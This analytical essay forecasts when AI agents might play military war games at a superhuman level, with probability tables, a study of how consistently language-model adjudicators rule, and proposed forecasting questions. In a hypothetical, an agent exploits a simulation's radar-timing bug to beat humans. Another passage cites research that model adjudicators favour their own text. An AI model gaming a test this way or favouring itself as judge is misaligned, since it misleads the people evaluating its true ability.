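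Forecasters sometimes change their forecasts a lot because of one piece of evidence. In its assessment of Anthropic, METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. Within days, Lifland and colleagues all thought that AI would probably replace human AI researchers in 2027. The most optimistic of them had previously given a 50 percent chance that this would happen before 2029. A big change can be right when a result is very surprising, and the group had not expected anything like this one. But METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and it describes much of the redacted evidence as open to several plausible interpretations. A war-game forecaster who uses the group's new date should treat it as one uncertain measurement, and should not count METR's estimate as separate support for it.

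### A range for each test

The **fixed-scenario test** depends mostly on whether somebody tries. The Generals.io agent came very close to the score that the sample criteria require, so the ability probably exists already for small closed war games. A simple model gives each year the same chance c that a team trains an agent for a suitable game and passes a public test. After t years, the probability is 1 − (1 − c)ᵗ. Counting from December 2026, two illustrative values of c give:

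| Chance per year | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | March 2027 | July 2028 | spring 2032 |
| 20% | May 2027 | January 2030 | spring 2037 |

For the **unseen-scenario test**, a forecaster can use the four dates from the trend, with the two years added for going from strong to superhuman play, and give each a weight. One illustrative set is 20 percent for each of the two that start at 27 hours, 30 percent for a one-hour start at the current pace, and 10 percent for a one-hour start at the slower pace. The remaining 20 percent allows for the trend not carrying over to war games at all. Multiplying by 0.8 and then by 0.5, as before, gives:

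| By the end of | The ability exists | Somebody has built the agent | It has passed a public test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 20% | 16% | 8% |
| 2030 | 40% | 32% | 16% |
| 2031 | 70% | 56% | 28% |
| 2033 | 80% | 64% | 32% |

On these numbers, the median date for the agent to exist is in 2031, and there is no median date for a public pass. The 56 percent probability for 2031 is consistent with Sentinel's forecast, which implies a minimum of about 35 percent after allowing for a possible catastrophe or slowdown.

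The table leaves out agents that learn by self-play, whose progress doesn't follow METR's trend. If, for illustration, one of them had an independent 30 percent chance of being good enough by the end of 2030, the chance that some agent is good enough by then would rise from 32 to 52 percent, and the median would move a year earlier. The true gain would be smaller, because both routes need access to the same simulations and so aren't fully independent.

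The **open-ended test** has no trend or set of past cases to forecast from. The best starting point is probably Sentinel's median of 2031 for all-round superhuman AI. Under the same assumptions, that date is an upper limit for this ability too. The chance of a public test is lower here because the sample criteria require 46 seminar games with expert teams and five judges. If that chance is, for illustration, 30 percent, a forecaster who is 50 percent confident of the ability by 2031 would put the chance of a public pass by then at only 15 percent.

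Changing one assumption at a time shows which ones are most worth working on. The comparison below does this for the unseen-scenario test. It starts from a one-hour horizon, a doubling time of 3.6 months and two years to get from strong to superhuman play, which together give a wait of 51 months.

| Change | Effect on the wait |
|---|---|
| Horizons double every 7 months | 25 months longer |
| Models start at 27 hours | 17 months shorter |
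| The game is ten times as long | 12 months longer |
| Superhuman play takes one more year instead of two | 12 months shorter |
| The starting horizon is wrong by a factor of 2.3 | 4 months either way |

Measuring directly how well today's models play war games would therefore help more than better statistics on METR's tasks. A few dozen games between a current model and competent people in *Command: Professional Edition* could show whether the one-hour guess is roughly right, and would cost a small fraction of what training an agent does. For the fixed-scenario test, lowering the annual chance from 35 to 20 percent delays the median by about 18 months and the 90 percent date by five years. News that a funded team had started work would therefore matter more than another benchmark score. The open-ended forecast depends most on whether anyone will pay for the games and the judges.

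## Why such forecasts are hard to check

Suppose a forecaster gives a 28 percent chance that an agent will pass a public version of the unseen-scenario test by the end of 2031. Finding out in January 2032 whether any agent did can be difficult, because war games produce fewer clear results than chess matches. Even if the answer is definite, judging whether 28 percent was a good estimate is a separate problem.

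### Games that nobody is trying to win

Some military war games are run to teach, which makes their results a poor test of a player's skill. In 1914 a Scientific American correspondent watched officers at the US Army War College study a map, and wrote that their exercise was "not played as a game, to see who will win". The officers wanted to gain experience and learn from their mistakes. The U.S. Army War College (2026) quotes this with approval in its account of Pacific Strategy, a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Instructors in that game sometimes changed outcomes so that students had to deal with a particular problem, such as recovering a disabled ship. This is sensible teaching, but if an AI agent commanded the students' side, its losses would depend partly on what the instructors wanted to teach.

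Beating human players may also be weak evidence of an agent's skill, because the players aren't always trying to win. Someone who tries a risky idea to see what happens may learn a lot and lose badly.

The best remedy is to use games that people do play to win, such as those in the Commandant's Cup. Marine Corps University runs the qualifying rounds by the Swiss system, which pairs players with similar results, so an agent that kept winning would face stronger opponents each time. But there are only four rounds, so if all 1,000 places are filled and no match is drawn, about 63 players will finish unbeaten. A perfect record would only put the agent level with them. The Cup's games are also closed, so they can't help with the open-ended test.

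For other games, the organisers could agree on a score beforehand, with points for ground held and ships saved. Players would then play for points, and a commander who earns ten points for holding a harbour on the last turn might wreck a fleet to do it. Matlin and colleagues make the related point that attempts to write rules for situations with complex social interactions tend to oversimplify what happens in the real world.

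### When the adjudicator decides who won

In an open-ended game, a clever plan succeeds only if the adjudicator thinks it would. Stephen Downes-Martin, a specialist in war-game design, therefore calls the adjudicator "the dominant player" rather than a neutral controller.

Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, measured how much rulings can vary when the adjudicator is a language model. The material was 378 player actions from nine games of a matrix-style exercise about an AI security incident. For each action, the player stated the odds of success, the adjudicator turned them into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided whether the action succeeded. Epstein kept every die roll the same and changed only how the target was set:

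- A rulebook set it.
- A model adjusted the rulebook's number.
- A model set it alone.
- A panel of four models set it together.

Epstein then had the same models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, rule on the same actions again. Between 3 and 6 percent of outcomes changed when the models adjusted the rulebook's number, compared with 14 to 16 percent when they set the number on their own.

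An overall success rate can hide such changes. The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only eight, because 24 reversals went one way and 16 the other. The hidden changes matter when a conclusion depends on a few rulings. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15, and most of the AI adjudicators changed how often it appeared.

The players followed a script, and Epstein hasn't shown that grading plans works the same way. If it does, it would seriously affect the open-ended test. Suppose a single AI judge gives an agent 16 wins out of 23, the minimum needed to pass, but would change a random 15 percent of its verdicts on a second reading. The agent would pass again only about 31 percent of the time. If 4.5 percent of the verdicts changed, it would pass again 58 percent of the time.

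A panel of judges reduces this kind of noise. If each of five judges independently departs from their usual view 15 percent of the time, a majority will do so at once less than 3 percent of the time. Organisers should also record the reason for every ruling and let outsiders examine the record. However, a panel can't remove a bias its members share, such as a liking for bold plans. Asking judges how sure they are may not help either, since the spread of opinion on Epstein's panel didn't show which rulings were fragile.

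Organisers can at least check whether human judges agree more often than chance would produce. Suppose two experts each prefer the AI in 80 percent of scenarios. Even if they voted without reading anything, they would agree 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they actually agree 76 percent of the time, a standard measure called kappa gives

kappa = (0.76 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.25

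On the kappa scale, 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, so the 76 percent is poor, although it sounds high. Even a high kappa wouldn't prove the experts right, because officers who attended the same staff college may share mistaken ideas.

The sample criteria include rewriting the records in a common style to keep the rating blind, but experts may still recognize an AI if its plans are unusual. A simple check is to ask the experts to guess which record is the AI's. If they are right much more than half the time, the rating wasn't blind.

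### Matlin's five failure modes

The problem gets worse when language models take several jobs in the same game. In an open-ended game, a model's words can determine both what a player attempts and what happens in the simulated world as a result. Matlin therefore wants an auditable safety case before any such game informs planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response. A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and it is auditable if outsiders can check it.

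Matlin thinks ordinary benchmarks can't provide this evidence. War games can't either, but they can expose faults in a model, which Matlin considers the proper use of open-ended war games today.

Holding models to a stricter standard than human adjudicators is reasonable, though perhaps not for a classroom exercise, because an organisation could run the same model in thousands of games and get the same mistake in all of them. Human adjudicators also make biased and unexplained rulings, and nobody demands a safety case from them, but they differ from one another.

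Matlin names five failure modes. The examples below are only illustrations, apart from the one from the Army War College.

| Failure mode | Example | Does it undermine a claim of superhuman play? |
|---|---|---|
| Decision laundering | A minister who has already decided to send a fleet cites a favourable game as the reason | Rarely, because it concerns how people use the result |
| Adjudication opacity | Army War College instructors gave a model no criteria for its rulings, so it chose its own | Yes, because nobody can tell whether the winner played better |
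| Role collapse | A model playing a reckless dictator behaves like a cautious diplomat | Only if the agent's opponents are models |
| Escalation through adjudication | A player orders a warning shot, and the adjudicator rules that it sank a ferry | Yes, if such rulings hurt one side more |
| Failure of strategic imagination | In a game held before Germany's 1940 attack on France, the adjudicator rules that tanks can't get through the Ardennes forest in time | Yes, if good but unusual moves fail |

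In the Army War College's case, the model compared the two sides' plans by how they balanced risk against decisiveness, combined different kinds of forces, and dealt with allies. The instructors thought these criteria generally matched their curriculum. They also decided the results of large battles themselves and corrected the model when it made things up. Without such supervision, a player could lose for ignoring an unannounced criterion.

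A claim of superhuman play is weakest when the same model plays and adjudicates, because both copies make the same errors. If the model's figure for a missile's range is 1,500 kilometres when the true range is 1,000, the agent will plan around the longer range and the adjudicator will rule that its attacks succeed. A human opponent who knows the true range will lose. The agent is also likely to produce arguments that sway the adjudicator, and Epstein cites research showing that models tend to favour their own text.

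A little favouritism from the adjudicator can make an agent look much stronger than it is. Suppose an agent and a human team are equally good. In 60 percent of their games the result is obvious, and each side wins half of those. The other 40 percent are close calls. If the adjudicator sides with the agent in three-quarters of the close calls, the agent wins 60 percent of all games (30 + 30). If the adjudicator sides with the agent in every close call, the agent wins 70 percent (30 + 40), which is about the score the open-ended test requires.

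Using another company's model as the adjudicator is an inexpensive precaution, but possibly a weak one. In Epstein's experiment, switching between Opus and Gemini changed the outcome only about 3 percentage points more often than running the same model twice. The two models might judge alike, and if so, they may also make the same mistakes. Human referees with no ties to the developer are better, and they should see each order without knowing who gave it. But they are slow and expensive, and people who know enough to referee a naval campaign often work for the navy that is paying for the game.

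### Learning the software's mistakes

Software that applies fixed rules is more consistent than any umpire, but it repeats any error in those rules. Suppose a simulation checks once a minute what each radar can see. A missile flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres between checks, so with good timing it could cross a 10-kilometre strip of radar cover unseen. An agent that plays millions of games may discover this without anyone noticing. It would then beat every human player in the simulation with a trick that would fail against a real radar.

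Some parts of war are hard to simulate. Eliahu Niewood, who directs studies and analysis for the US Air Force, said in November 2026 that the fog of war is "not something we really know how to incorporate" into war games. Commanders in a real war get late, garbled and contradictory reports, and part of their skill is acting sensibly despite them. A simulation that leaves this out can't measure that skill, so an AI that beats humans in it might be superhuman only at an easier task. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports Niewood's suggestion that AI might help by simulating the personalities of commanders and operators. However, *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (Li and Tao, 2026) warns that developers usually optimise and test such agents for goals that don't match the needs of a scientific simulation. A simulated commander's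 confusion could make a game more entertaining without resembling the confusion of real commanders.

Organisers can test whether an agent has learned warfare or just the software by repeating the match in a second simulation built by different people. The agent and its opponents have to play again, with no retraining in between, because replaying their recorded orders isn't enough. When a ship that sank in the first simulation survives in the second, both players would want to give different orders. If the agent wins 80 percent of games in the first simulation and 50 percent in the second, much of its advantage probably came from the first simulation's quirks or from familiarity with it. If it wins 80 percent in both, the claim that it has learned warfare is much stronger, though both simulations may use the same wrong figure for a missile's range.

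Another check is to simulate a past battle using the real commanders' orders and see whether the result resembles what happened. The Western Approaches Tactical Unit worked in the opposite direction, from games to reality, and its games led it to a theory about German submarines that turned out to be true. But each battle happened only once, and luck may have decided it. The weapons that matter most today have appeared in few battles, and Losey points out that China hasn't recently fought a major regional war that Americans could observe. Historical battles are also a bad test of a language model's own play, because its training data probably includes how they ended.

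Scenarios sealed in advance avoid that last problem. A referee writes them, keeps them secret and publishes a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that would change if anyone altered the file. After the match, anyone can use the fingerprints to confirm that the players faced the original scenarios. But the fingerprints can't show whether someone leaked the scenarios to the developer, and new scenarios are still subject to all the errors in the software that runs them.

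### Games played once, or in secret

Nobody is going to repeat Global 21 to see whether it would end the same way, as an organiser could with a card game. League and Dawson find that even games presented as analytic, meaning that their designers treat them as experiments, have mostly lacked adequate statistics and enough control games. Players also vary from day to day, and a game pushes them to act more strongly than real life does.

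A cheaper approach is to save a large game at an important moment and give that position to many teams and to the agent. For example, 20 teams could each play the third day of a campaign from the same starting point. Compton and colleagues report that the simulation tools in Global 21 stored information after the game for later analysis, which should make this easier. But an agent that excels on the third day could still be hopeless on the first two, when it has to build up supplies and decide where to fight.

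War colleges could also help by playing the same scenario many times. The Army War College wants Pacific Strategy to be simple enough for 400 students in 24 seminars to play, which would produce 24 games a year from one scenario. Different instructors would adjudicate the games, so some of the variation in the results would come from the instructors rather than the players.

Secrecy is harder to fix, and it affects even teaching games. The Army War College warned that Pacific Strategy, though fictional and unclassified, used real-world information that could reveal patterns in how Americans think. It wants future games to run on a closed network. An organisation may also announce a victory without publishing any data, as with the reported results from China.

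A referee with a security clearance could watch a secret match and publish only the number of games, the score and the conditions. Outsiders would have to trust the referee, and they would also need to know how many matches had been played. Suppose a developer secretly tests ten agents that are no better than their human opponents, and each has a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent, and the developer could announce only that result. Registering matches before they start would prevent this only if the developer registered all of them.

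A forecasting question can avoid some of the trouble by asking about a public demonstration, as the sample criteria do. But then no one can score a forecast of the ability itself. If a forecaster gives a 56 percent chance that somebody will have built the agent by the end of 2031, and no public match has taken place by then, the forecaster may never find out whether anyone had built it.

### Scoring the forecast

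When a question does have a clear answer, forecasters usually score themselves with the Brier score, named after Glenn Brier, an American meteorologist. If p is the probability that the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, then

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower Brier scores are better. A forecast of 28 percent scores 0.28² = 0.08 if the event doesn't happen and 0.72² = 0.52 if it does. Someone who always says 50 percent always scores 0.25.

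The squaring is there to reward honesty. Suppose a forecaster really believes 28 percent and considers what to announce:

| Announced probability | Expected Brier score | Expected score without squaring |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 28% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A forecaster who believes an event has a 28 percent chance of happening expects the best Brier score by announcing 28 percent. If the score did not square the error, the forecaster would do best by announcing zero, which would hide the event's substantial chance of happening. A scoring rule is called proper if people expect their best score when they state what they really believe.

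A single score reveals little about a forecaster's skill. Suppose an event has a 28 percent chance of happening, and Ana forecasts 28 percent while Ben forecasts 56 percent. Ben still has a 28 percent chance of getting the better score. Over ten independent questions like this, Ana would finish ahead 88 percent of the time, and it would take about 30 questions to raise that to 95 percent. Few people will ever answer 30 questions about war-game AI, and the outcomes wouldn't be independent, because one very fast military simulator could make several of the events happen in the same year.

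Forecasts of distant dates also give slow feedback. A forecaster can split one into yearly questions, such as whether an agent will play at superhuman level by the end of 2029, 2030 or 2031, but scores from the early years hardly distinguish between forecasters. If one forecaster gives 8 percent for 2029 and another gives 2 percent, and it doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.0064 and 0.0004. Both are close to zero, the perfect score, although one forecaster thought the event four times as likely as the other did. By the time their scores differ much, they may have changed their methods or stopped forecasting.

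Interim questions, about smaller events on the way, give faster feedback. They are most useful when people who expect superhuman play soon would answer them differently from people who expect it late. Forecasters can also use the results to decide when to change their long-range estimates. But a forecaster who does well on one-year questions may not do well on ten-year ones, and this is hard to check because hardly any ten-year questions about AI have been resolved.

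### Three questions for 2027 and 2028

The first question uses the Marines' current tournament, which Harper reports will end on April 1, 2027:

> By July 31, 2027, will the Marine Corps, Marine Corps University or Strategy Robot have published (a) an overall score for the AI agent in the Mindgame Tournament of at least 70 percent over at least 50 games, (b) a lower overall score over at least 50 games, or (c) no overall score covering at least 50 games? A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point.

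The three probabilities must add up to 100 percent. Answer (a) would raise the estimated probability that a strong agent exists for a professional simulation, though doubts about the scenarios and the entrants would remain. Answer (c) would mainly be evidence about openness. A forecaster who had put the chance of a public test at 50 percent should probably lower it a little, since even a tournament with prizes had produced no usable record.

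The second question concerns how well language models play today, which made a large difference to the projected dates:

> By December 31, 2027, will anyone have published the records of at least 50 games in which a language-model agent scored at least 50 percent against human players? The game must be one used in a Commandant's Cup qualifying round. The model must have had no training aimed at that game, though it may read the rules. Each opponent must have finished in the top quarter of a qualifying tournament and must play both sides equally often.

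If the question resolves Yes, that would suggest the assumed one-hour starting horizon was too pessimistic. The question could resolve No because the models lost or because nobody tried, so it helps to ask separately whether anyone will publish 50 such games, whatever the result.

The third is an easier version of the open-ended test:

> By December 31, 2028, will a published study have found that experts preferred an AI agent's play to that of experienced human teams in more than half of at least ten open-ended scenarios? At least three experts must judge each scenario without being told which side was the AI. The adjudicators must be people with no ties to the agent's developer. The study must include every ruling and the reasons for it, and report how often the experts agreed.

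Six wins in ten scenarios could easily happen by luck, so a Yes should change the long-range forecast only modestly. This question is also the most likely of the three to resolve No for lack of money, because ten scenarios require 20 games, human adjudicators for every game, and experts to read the records.
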